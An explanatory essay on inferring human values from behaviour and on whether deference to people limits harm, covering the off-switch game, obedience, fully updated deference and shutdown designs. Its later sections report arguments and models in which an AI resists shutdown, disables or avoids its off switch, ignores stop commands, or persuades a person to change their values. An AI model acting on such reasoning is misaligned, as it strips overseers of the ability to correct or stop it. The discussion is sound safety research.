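where p(a) is the share of past choices that went to option a. If the person's own estimates improve quickly enough, the system's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many observations cut it to about a tenth. The guarantee is weaker for options that the person rarely chooses.

This result shows that a learner can recover from human errors it has not modelled in detail, provided that people outgrow them, because early mistakes become a shrinking share of the record. But the proof assumes that the person's estimates converge to the truth. If flattery still adds 2 to an answer's apparent value on the thousandth day, the learner converges on the inflated value.

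A designer could learn about human error from examples instead of specifying in advance how people make mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, then training a model to go directly from behaviour to reward. This requires suitable tasks, and people's mistakes on them must resemble their mistakes elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

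### How well language models predict human choices

Optimists expect capable AI systems to work out how people err without much help from designers. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human behaviour, including most of what psychologists have published about bias, and recent work has tested how well they can predict that behaviour.

The strongest evidence for the optimistic reply comes from Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on the results of psychology experiments covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a commentary on the work, Centaur outperformed every specialised model that researchers had built for a single task. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*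 (2026) reports that it also predicted behaviour better than the original Llama model and existing cognitive models on tasks that were not in its training data. The optimistic reply depends on this ability to carry regularities in human behaviour over to new tasks.

Language models without this training are less reliable stand-ins for people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that they made nearly optimal choices in psychological decision tasks but did not decide the way people do. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that in two simple games they departed from ideal play in the same ways as people, but to a greater degree. In rock-paper-scissors, many models responded to a loss with the same kind of switch more than 60% of the time, whereas people used a variety of strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, models cooperated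 more when told that the game had no fixed end, even if the chance of another round was zero.

The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) also reports mixed results. Language models discounted future rewards more steeply than people and were more susceptible to nudges, but they chose more consistently between gambles. Overall, their behaviour fell between human bias and economic rationality.

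Most of these studies measured how the models themselves choose. That matters if a designer uses a model in place of a human rater, but it is weak evidence of how well the model could predict a person's choices if asked to. A chess champion can often predict a beginner's blunder without making it. The Centaur results are more relevant to the optimistic reply, and they suggest that prediction will not be the main obstacle.

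### Predicting errors and recognising them

Predicting what people will choose is different from recognising which of their choices are mistakes. Centaur learned from records of what people chose. A perfect predictor of people's answers to the Linda problem would give a high probability to "feminist bank teller", and the prediction would be just as accurate whether or not that answer was a mistake. *Not Even Wrong* makes a related criticism, that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur's creators took its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign of some underlying similarity to human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about Centaur.

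In the flattery example, raters who value flattery and raters who are merely swayed by it make the same choices, so better prediction alone can't tell them apart. But a good predictor can still provide useful evidence if designers use it to predict what the same raters would choose with the flattery removed. If the model has learned how flattery affects people, it should predict that 73% would choose the correct answer. Researchers can also extract simpler explanations from such a model. *Predicting Program Comprehension* describes how Binz and colleagues repeatedly refined an interpretable model of one task until its predictions were nearly as good as Centaur's. A similar process might produce explicit descriptions of biases that designers could add to a human model.

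Models may also get better at recognizing biases as they become more capable. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking scored above 93% on every bias in Horter and colleagues' smaller collection, while the much smaller judge they used on the larger collection averaged 82%, even after they corrected its backwards scores. The two judges faced different questions, so this is only weak evidence of a trend. But stronger models will plausibly be better at spotting textbook biases, because textbooks explain both the mistake and the correct answer. The optimistic reply is probably right about such questions.

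One remaining difficulty is that if the judge catches 25 biases and misses four, the reward model still gives high scores to answers that exploit those four. A more extensive search finds such answers more often, so the judge has to improve along with the system it is helping to train. Whether judges improve fast enough has to be tested at several levels of optimisation.

Many choices also have no established correct answer. Probability theory shows that the Linda raters made a mistake, but no comparable standard shows whether someone who takes £100 today over £110 next month is being impatient or needs the money. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend doing so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

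Even the question about removing flattery depends on a judgement of this kind, because asking it assumes that the choice people make without flattery is the one that reflects their values. That seems right for someone checking a medical dose, but a person who shares a poem with a chatbot may want the encouragement.

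## Whether errors can be told from values without knowing the values

Someone who shares a poem with a chatbot may value encouragement, or may just be susceptible to flattery. A reward learner seems to need the person's values to tell which, but those values are what it is meant to infer. If there is no way around this circularity, nobody can say which model of human error is better.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a learner cannot work out what a person wants, even from complete knowledge of the person's behaviour, unless it starts with some assumption about how the person errs.

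### Four explanations of a burnt tongue

They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains the person's intelligence, habits and biases, and it turns the reward into a policy π, the full list of what the person does in each situation:

p(R) = π

The learner sees π and must infer p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by giving the learner the whole of π, so further observation would not help. The equation still has too many solutions, because any reward function, however absurd, produces exactly the observed behaviour when combined with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

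Suppose someone makes a cup of tea, drinks it immediately and burns their tongue. Almost anyone would say that this person likes tea, dislikes burns and misjudged the heat. But three other readings fit just as well:

| Reading | How the person chooses | What the person wants | What a system maximising that reward does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | Fairly well, but misjudges heat | Tea without a burn | Serves the tea cooler |
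| Perfect planner | Always takes the highest-scoring action | 1 for drinking scalding tea, 0 for anything else | Serves scalding tea |
| Perverse planner | Always takes the lowest-scoring action | −1 for drinking scalding tea, 0 for anything else | Keeps hot tea away |
| Fixed habit | Ignores rewards | 0 for everything | Has no reason to do anything |

Each of these readings extends to everything the person does. The perfect-planner reading assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation, and the perverse reading assigns −1. The sensible reading also has a reversed version, in which the person hates tea, enjoys burns and is very bad at getting what they want. A system acting on that version might serve them scalding coffee. Both versions fit the same behaviour. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two reversals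 cancel.

A Bayesian learner changes its odds between two explanations only when one predicts the data better. These readings all predict the same behaviour, so after a million cups of tea the odds are the same as at the start. In the flattery example, the learner went wrong because its noise model could not express the truth. This learner considers the true explanation, but no observation raises its odds against the others.

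Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that the possible loss is large. Whatever the system does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the human's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists also face many explanations that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity does not rule out the perverse reading, even though that reading looks contrived.

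Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the program for the simplest planner and reward that fit the behaviour is a million bits long. Running that planner on that reward produces the behaviour, π. A few more instructions turn π into the perfect-planner reading, in which the reward gives 1 to whatever π does and the planner takes the highest-scoring action. If those instructions need a few hundred bits, the perfect-planner reading is at most a few hundred bits longer than the simplest explanation. The same goes for the perverse and fixed-habit readings.

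The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the sensible reading. But it holds for any language that can express these few operations briefly. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help, because the perfect planner is trivial and so is the reward in the fixed-habit reading. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three readings, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

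Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible reading is much more complex than these. A sensible reading has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible reading also has to settle what counts as a bias, which people dispute and the behaviour does not determine. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to do this.

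A good objection to this part of the argument is that human brains may really work by planning towards goals. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might then contain the person's true planner and reward. If it does, the perfect-planner reading would be slightly longer than the true one, because it would contain the true one plus extra instructions. Whether brains work this way is an open question that the arguments about complexity don't settle.

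But the objection does not rule out the reversed reading, which flips the sign of the reward and has the person minimise it instead of maximising it. A program that minimises penalties is about as long as one that maximises rewards, so if simplicity decided between "likes tea" and "hates tea and always gets it wrong", the answer would depend on quirks of the programming language.

Physicists can ignore duplicates of this kind because laws of physics with two cancelling minus signs make the same predictions as the usual laws. A reward learner, however, keeps the reward and replaces the person's planner with a better one. If the learned reward is the negated one, the new planner doesn't cancel the minus sign, and the system pursues the opposite of what the person wants.

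### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Other ambiguities about rewards are easier to resolve. If the driver who always went through the village had a bypass available, their choice of route could show whether they wanted to visit the village or only to reach the beach. If people planned perfectly, observing them in enough different environments would settle such questions.

If the driver might plan badly, taking the bypass is weaker evidence of what the driver wants. A driver who takes it may want to reach the beach quickly, or may want to see the village and have taken the wrong turn. Observing the driver on more roads would not settle which, because the same readings that applied to the burnt tongue would fit the driver's behaviour on any possible road.

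Steinhardt and Evans give a more realistic example. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think he would relapse whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well in real situations and many hypothetical ones. But most people wouldn't want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments. Steinhardt and Evans deny that not offering them would impose someone else's values on Bob, because his smoking doesn't show that he values it. They conclude that standard methods would fail to learn his values even from unlimited data about hypothetical situations.

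Bob may prefer to smoke, and be wrong about himself if he says otherwise, but we can't tell from the record of his smoking whether this is true.

Christiano posed the same problem in 2015 and called it the "easy goal inference problem" because it leaves out the practical obstacles. The learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano still considered the problem wide open. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and he wanted to know what would still be missing once it had.

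Christiano thought that a simple model of error was good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also thought that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

### What people assume about one another

People nevertheless regularly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

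A designer might be able to get these assumptions from a language model. Language models learn from text in which people explain each other's behaviour, regret their own, and blame drink, tiredness or bad advice, so they have probably learned most of the everyday distinctions between wanting something and making a mistake.

The designer still has to tell the learner to use those distinctions and decide whose to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling problem. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

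Asking people what they want doesn't help in the mathematical setting, because speech is behaviour too, and a perverse planner could make someone who hates tea say they love it. To use speech as evidence, a designer has to assume that people's sincere statements about what they want are mostly true. Few people would object to this assumption, and it rules out the three strange readings of the burnt tongue. It helps less with Bob, who might say in the morning that he wants to quit and in the evening that he doesn't. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their values.

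Another possible assumption is that people choose more in line with their values when they take longer to decide, consult experts or try the options first. Steinhardt and Evans note that if this is right, a learner could discover people's values by predicting what they would choose after enough reflection.

Suppose 73% of raters pick the flattering answer when they have a minute to choose, and 27% do when they have a day. A designer who has the learner rely on the slower choices will get the right ranking without knowing beforehand which answer is better.

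The human model also has to be able to represent the errors that the normative assumption implies. A pretrained learner that started with odds of a million to one in favour of the correct answer lost that advantage after about 30 biased comparisons, because its noise model could explain the raters' choices only by supposing that they valued flattery. If the human model also has a term for being swayed by flattery, one explanation is that the correct answer is worth 1 more but flattery adds 2 to the other answer's apparent worth. Another is that the correct answer is worth 1 less and flattery adds nothing. Both predict that 73% of raters will pick the flattering answer, so the raters' choices are no evidence for or against the normative assumption, and the odds stay at a million to one.

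A learner might also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who matches an opponent's very confident bet. Two exactly opposite rewards could explain this choice. The player may want the money and have judged from the cards that they would probably win, or they may want to please the opponent by losing and have judged from the opponent's confidence that they would probably lose.

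If the player were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour, though they would have to trust that the names in the code are accurate. To do the same with a human brain, they would first have to work out which activity represents the chance of winning.

### An early attempt to learn the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner could infer from a few weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That does not exclude the reversed reading, so they also assumed either that the learner knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person was close to optimal, and tried each version.

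The researchers simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network modelled how each person planned. In the first version, the network learned this from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and the researchers then worked backwards through it to find the rewards in 1,000 further examples. In the second version, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together until they fitted the person's behaviour.

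They measured how much of the available reward a system could collect by acting on what the learner had inferred:

| Learner's assumption | Average share of the available reward |
| --- | --- |
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person follows the noise model | 79.7% |
| Some rewards are known, and the planner is learned | 89.5% |
| The person is close to optimal, and the planner is learned | 86.4% |
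| The planner is learned with neither form of help | 2.6% |

Learning the planner therefore beat both fixed assumptions, but only with some help from outside the data. Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because they judged that using a neural network as the planner lost far more reward than learning the biases gained. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation obtained 98% of the reward, while the networks obtained about 87%. The exact calculation also obtained about 96% for people who gave in to nearby temptations, even though it wrongly treated them as near-optimal. Across the full range of simulated people, it averaged only 72%.

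Better networks would presumably reduce this loss, as Shah and colleagues expected. They were more doubtful about the assumption that people plan consistently, because real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### How economists separate mistakes from preferences

Economists face the same problem when they judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. People's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as where a cafeteria displays the cake. Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, calls this preference purification.

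*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes several versions of the approach. In one, Bernheim and Rangel separate the objects on offer from the conditions in which a person chooses. If someone picks fruit over cake wherever the cafeteria puts them, fruit ranks higher. If the choice depends on the placement, their method gives no ranking unless the economist can discard some of the choices because something impaired the person's attention or reasoning.

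Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people prefer more money to less and a higher chance of a better outcome to a lower one. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads three times, and someone would rather win £10 if the next toss is tails than take a 65% chance of £10. Their choice shows that they believe tails is more than 65% likely. This is a mistake, because the chance is 50%, and an economist can work out what they would have chosen if they had known that.

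Both methods rely on normative assumptions, though fairly modest ones. The coin example has a known right answer, like the questions Horter and colleagues used. Infante and colleagues accept that purification can work in such cases. For example, when energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, it is reasonable to say that a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake.

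They object to purification where no such standard exists. In one experiment, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong. In another experiment, workers choosing free snacks for delivery a week later picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon than after lunch. An economist could discard the afternoon choices because hunger distorted them, or the lunchtime choices because people who have just eaten forget what hunger is like. The same doubt applies to the hungry shopper with the overfull trolley.

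Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They test this idea by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit would be. But reasoning may not determine how to weigh pleasure against health. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner can take whichever is at the front without making a mistake, and Joe has no purified preference for an economist to discover.

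*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. This avoids the implausible psychology, but consistency alone can't show which of two conflicting preferences to change, since the students could be consistent about the mug at either price.

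### When there may be no hidden preference

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) try to explain behaviour without assuming underlying preferences. In their theory, people act by completing a pattern of what someone like them does in a situation like this one, much as a language model continues a text. They hold that tastes emerge from experience and culture, and that standards of rationality are norms that differ between communities. They accept that people respond to incentives, but argue that their theory explains this more simply than theories based on reward.

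On this view, the fixed-habit reading of the burnt tongue comes close to describing how people work, as long as the habit can respond to context.

Even if the theory is right, things can still go well or badly for people, as when someone burns their tongue. But a learner that looks for a hidden reward will sometimes infer one that doesn't exist. Suppose Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and cake is at the front on 60% of days. A learner with β = 1 infers that cake is worth ln(60/40), or about 0.4, more to him than fruit. A system that maximises this reward will give him cake every day because of how the cafeteria arranged its counter. A learner that followed Bernheim and Rangel would leave cake and fruit unranked.

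### How much a designer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of Hume's point that factual statements alone never imply what ought to be. A designer can't avoid this limit, but can say what counts as evidence of someone's values without knowing all of those values. Similarly, you can check kitchen scales with one known weight, without knowing the weight of everything you will put on them. Assumptions such as "sincere statements are mostly true" and "trust the slower choice" can serve a similar purpose, because a designer can adopt them without knowing what people will say or choose.

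In ordinary cases, then, a designer can tell errors from values using modest assumptions, without circular reasoning. The reasoning comes closer to being circular when the assumptions conflict. If Bob resolves to quit smoking each morning and lights a cigarette each evening, a designer who decides which of these reflects his values is supplying part of the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set of assumptions and enough data would settle most cases, but they left finding such a set for later work.

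An incomplete set may be enough to avoid the worst outcomes. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people value many things for the sake of other things. Suppose a vaccination cuts someone's chance of flu from 20% to 5%, and having flu is worth −10 to them. The vaccination is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, and a learner that sees them get vaccinated can infer that they want to avoid flu.

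This kind of inference also covers events that nobody has experienced. People have never had a chance to show how they feel about a new kind of global catastrophe, but we can infer that they would want to avoid one, because it would destroy most of what they have shown they care about. That conclusion doesn't depend on how disputes about mugs, snacks and cigarettes are settled.

This is a good reply to the claim that a learner needs a complete theory of error before it can be safe. But it assumes that people pursue their aims fairly competently, so it offers no protection from a learner that still treats the reversed reading as plausible. It also leaves many smaller harms unresolved. For example, de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they smoke only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

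Greater capability does not help a learner choose between readings that predict the same behaviour. It can help the learner apply an assumption its designer supplied, for instance by predicting what raters would choose after a day's thought. But a more capable system can affect more outcomes, so it has to be right about more of what people value.

A system with enough influence can change the behaviour it is trying to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this can make an unlikely interpretation dangerous. Suppose a system is 95% confident that Joe's present values are his real ones, and gives a 5% probability to his real values being whatever he wants after skilled persuasion. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving him alone is worth 0.5 under both interpretations. Persuading him to want something very easy to provide is worth 1 under the unlikely interpretation and 0.48 under the other.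 The expected value of persuading him is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.48, or 0.506, which is higher than 0.5, so the system persuades him.

With these figures, the system must give the unlikely reading a probability of about 4% before persuasion is worthwhile. If it were skilled enough to change what Joe wants with a loss of only 0.001 by his present values, a probability of 0.2% would be enough.

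## Whether deference to people limits the harm

A wrong reward does no damage until a system acts on it, so a person who stops the system in time can prevent the harm even if it has mislearned their values. A learner that is uncertain about its reward has a reason to let people stop it, because a stop command is evidence that its plan is bad. If every reward learner deferred to people for this reason, designers could manage without a complete theory of human error.

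### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, such as booking them a holiday. It can act immediately, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot aims only to maximise value for the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

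Suppose the person never errs, so they allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. If the robot expects the action to be good on balance, its expected gain from waiting instead of acting is

gain = Pr(U < 0) × (average loss when U < 0)

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be harmful. The result depends on the person's decision being related to U. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whatever U was, the robot would learn nothing by leaving the switch exposed.

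For people who sometimes err, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noise model. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

gain = σ² · S − |μ| · C

S is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving the action rises with U, and C is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. The robot should wait when the first term is larger than the second. It therefore has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain, and more reason to act without permission when it has a strong expectation and the person is unreliable. Acting without permission is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

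### When the learner is confidently wrong

The car has good reason to be confident. A reward learner with a wrong human model can be just as confident without good reason. Suppose a robot's belief about U has a mean of 1 while the true value is −1, the same mistake as in the flattery example. Letting a perfect judge decide would really gain 1, because the judge would stop the action. The robot's estimate of the gain is much smaller:

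| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Probability it gives to the action being harmful | Its expected gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 1 in 560,000 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the person is equally likely to make the wrong decision whatever is at stake. A small penalty for asking has the same effect as a small error rate. If the penalty for interrupting the person is 0.01, the robot should ask in the first row but not in the other two.

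The learner in the flattery example would reach these three levels of certainty after roughly 5, 20 and 80 comparisons. As it collects more data, it loses its reason to defer without its mistake getting any smaller.

Even if the robot waits, it can dismiss the person's answer because of its noise model. Suppose it estimates U, the action's value, at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and assumes the person has β = 3. Such a person would mistakenly stop an action worth 1 about 5% of the time. When the person says stop, the robot treats the command as a probable slip and lowers its estimate only to about 0.83. If the robot treated repeated commands as independent choices, about eleven would be needed to bring the estimate below zero. With a standard deviation of 1, a single command would be enough.

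A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. But a designer who is wrong about how people err will also misjudge how much uncertainty the evidence supports.

### How obedient a robot should be

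In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in every round and infers the person's values from those orders. They proved that the best possible robot always obeys a person who never errs. If the person sometimes errs, a robot with a correct model does better by disobeying some orders. If a designer requires complete obedience, the robot therefore cannot outperform the person.

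In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot chose among ten actions with ten features and used maximum likelihood to infer how much the person valued each feature. The person was quite unreliable, with a β of 0.5 (2 in their notation, which uses the inverse). The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. With a less reliable person, the robot gained more in the end but took longer to get there.

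The researchers then gave the robot wrong models. A wrong β didn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot did, since it altered only the scale of the inferred reward. When the model left out features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually gained as much as possible from acting independently. These results favour richer reward models, at least when the person's errors are random, as they were in every simulation.

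Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often a reward inferred from just one order would have led it to follow that order. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check. A robot that fails keeps obeying permanently. The safeguard improved performance when the robot was missing features and made no difference when it had the right ones.

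The check catches a robot that can't explain the orders it receives. But the learner in the flattery example would pass, because it can explain every choice by supposing that raters value flattery. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar failure. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The person always chooses the good action, and the robot predicts this perfectly but then performs the bad one itself. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could pass the check and ignore stop commands from then on.

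### The problem of fully updated deference

In *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky objects to relying on uncertainty because an uncertain AI can avoid being switched off, observe people until it has learned all it can about their values, and then act on what it has learned. This objection would apply even if the AI took every stop command seriously.

Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is the right one and that people know which. If it acts now on a compromise between the three goals, it expects to achieve 40% of the best possible result. If it lets people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves, it expects them to achieve 70%, so shutting down is better than acting now. But if it stays on, works out the right goal from people's behaviour and pursues it more skilfully than they could, it expects to achieve 100%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist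 shutdown from the start.

Making the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing more about the right goal would not prevent this, because it would remove the AI's reason to shut down. The AI was willing to shut down only because it expected people to pursue the right goal well, and if they do, their behaviour reveals what it is.

An AI that stopped deferring to people would do them little harm if it had learned their real values. The danger is that it finishes learning and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask about colours, but if every possibility it considers involves paperclips, no objection can persuade it to stop making them.

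Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted a version of this problem. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *Fully updated deference is not a strong argument* argues that uncertainty about the objective still seems to have several safety benefits over a fixed objective, but allows that the approach may have other problems that nobody can solve.

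A blog post, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, shows how easily deference can fail when the game lasts longer. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the person responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down. The robot accepts that the proposal was bad, but another action might be useful in the remaining 99 rounds, so it does nothing for one round and then proposes something else. The post fixes this case by letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down", so the robot can take "shut down" to mean it has nothing useful left to offer.

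According to the post, these failures may also be fairly mild, since a disobedient robot usually pauses or gathers information and rarely carries out the plan that the person rejected. This is less reassuring if the robot, instead of believing the person, has concluded that the stop command was a mistake. A commenter on the post argued that the trouble comes from a wrong model of people's errors, not from the errors themselves.

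### Later versions of the game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the original result to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, objected that this version represents an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst outcome. In their version, the person has limited judgement and first sends the robot a message made up of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot infers the person's tastes from these choices, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep to the old one or ask.

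Benavoli and colleagues proved that a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a person who makes random errors. If asking carries any penalty, it shouldn't defer even to a perfectly rational person. They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy preferences. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes, but it sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that tracked uncertainty.

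This is a problem for ordinary reward models, which usually output one score for each answer and no measure of doubt. Adding one would help with random errors. But Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot and the person both know how the person's noise is distributed, so their result does not apply when a learner mistakes systematic errors for noise.

What each side knows matters too. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proved that an AI sometimes does better by not deferring even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an AI has obtained code to delete some files. It knows whether the code is written for version 1 or version 2 of the operating system, but only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely:

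| Computer | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to approve when the computer is version 2 and refuse when it is version 1, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs version-1 code without asking and asks only about version-2 code, the average rises to 1.75. It can safely skip asking about version-1 code because that code does little damage on the wrong computer.

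Garber and colleagues also proved that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. In intermediate cases, giving the person more information sometimes, counterintuitively, makes the AI defer less. A more capable AI will often know more about the world than its users, which gives it less reason to defer to them. But if it has misread their values, knowing more facts won't correct the mistake.

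Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions two further assumptions behind the original result. An AI might not value learning, or it might not be certain that deferring to people would teach it their actual preferences.

### Requiring deference outright

The best reply to these objections is that deference doesn't have to depend on the learner's uncertainty. A designer can make the system stop when told to, whatever it infers about the command.

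Carey compares the two approaches in a game in which a robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward. If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, then in 5% of games it ignores the person and causes a loss of 50. The person can gain at most 2 in any game, so they lose on average whatever orders they give. If the robot is hard-coded to shut down on command, the person can stop it whenever the reward is faulty, and the average result rises to 0.9.

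This advantage disappears if the robot can choose a route on which the button doesn't work. Carey also tried giving the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it expected from continuing. The robot then left the button alone if avoiding it had a small drawback, but avoided it if doing so brought a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's parts. Carey prefers a simple, separately verified shutdown module that the system has no incentive to remove.

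*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five separate scores. The highest priority is waiting for a person's decision, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights ensure that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. Suppose waiting earns +1 and acting without permission earns −1, with a weight of 10, while the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and has a weight of 1. A system that acts without permission then loses 20 points compared with waiting, and can gain at most 2 from the task. It will therefore wait even if it is certain its action is good and thinks the person often errs.

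Nayebi also proved that if the system learns these scores imperfectly, its chance of breaking a safety rule is at most proportional to the error. The learned reward for the task can therefore be badly wrong as long as the scores for deference and the other safety rules are nearly right, and those scores are much less to learn than everything a person values.

Other designs have the same aim. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between being active for a shorter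 or longer time. These agents would also not need to be uncertain about their goals.

A fixed requirement to obey shutdown requests also has to deal with the toddler in the car. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests specifying the circumstances in which a system must obey. The designer could then exclude the toddler in advance, so the car wouldn't have to judge whether its passenger was rational enough to be obeyed.

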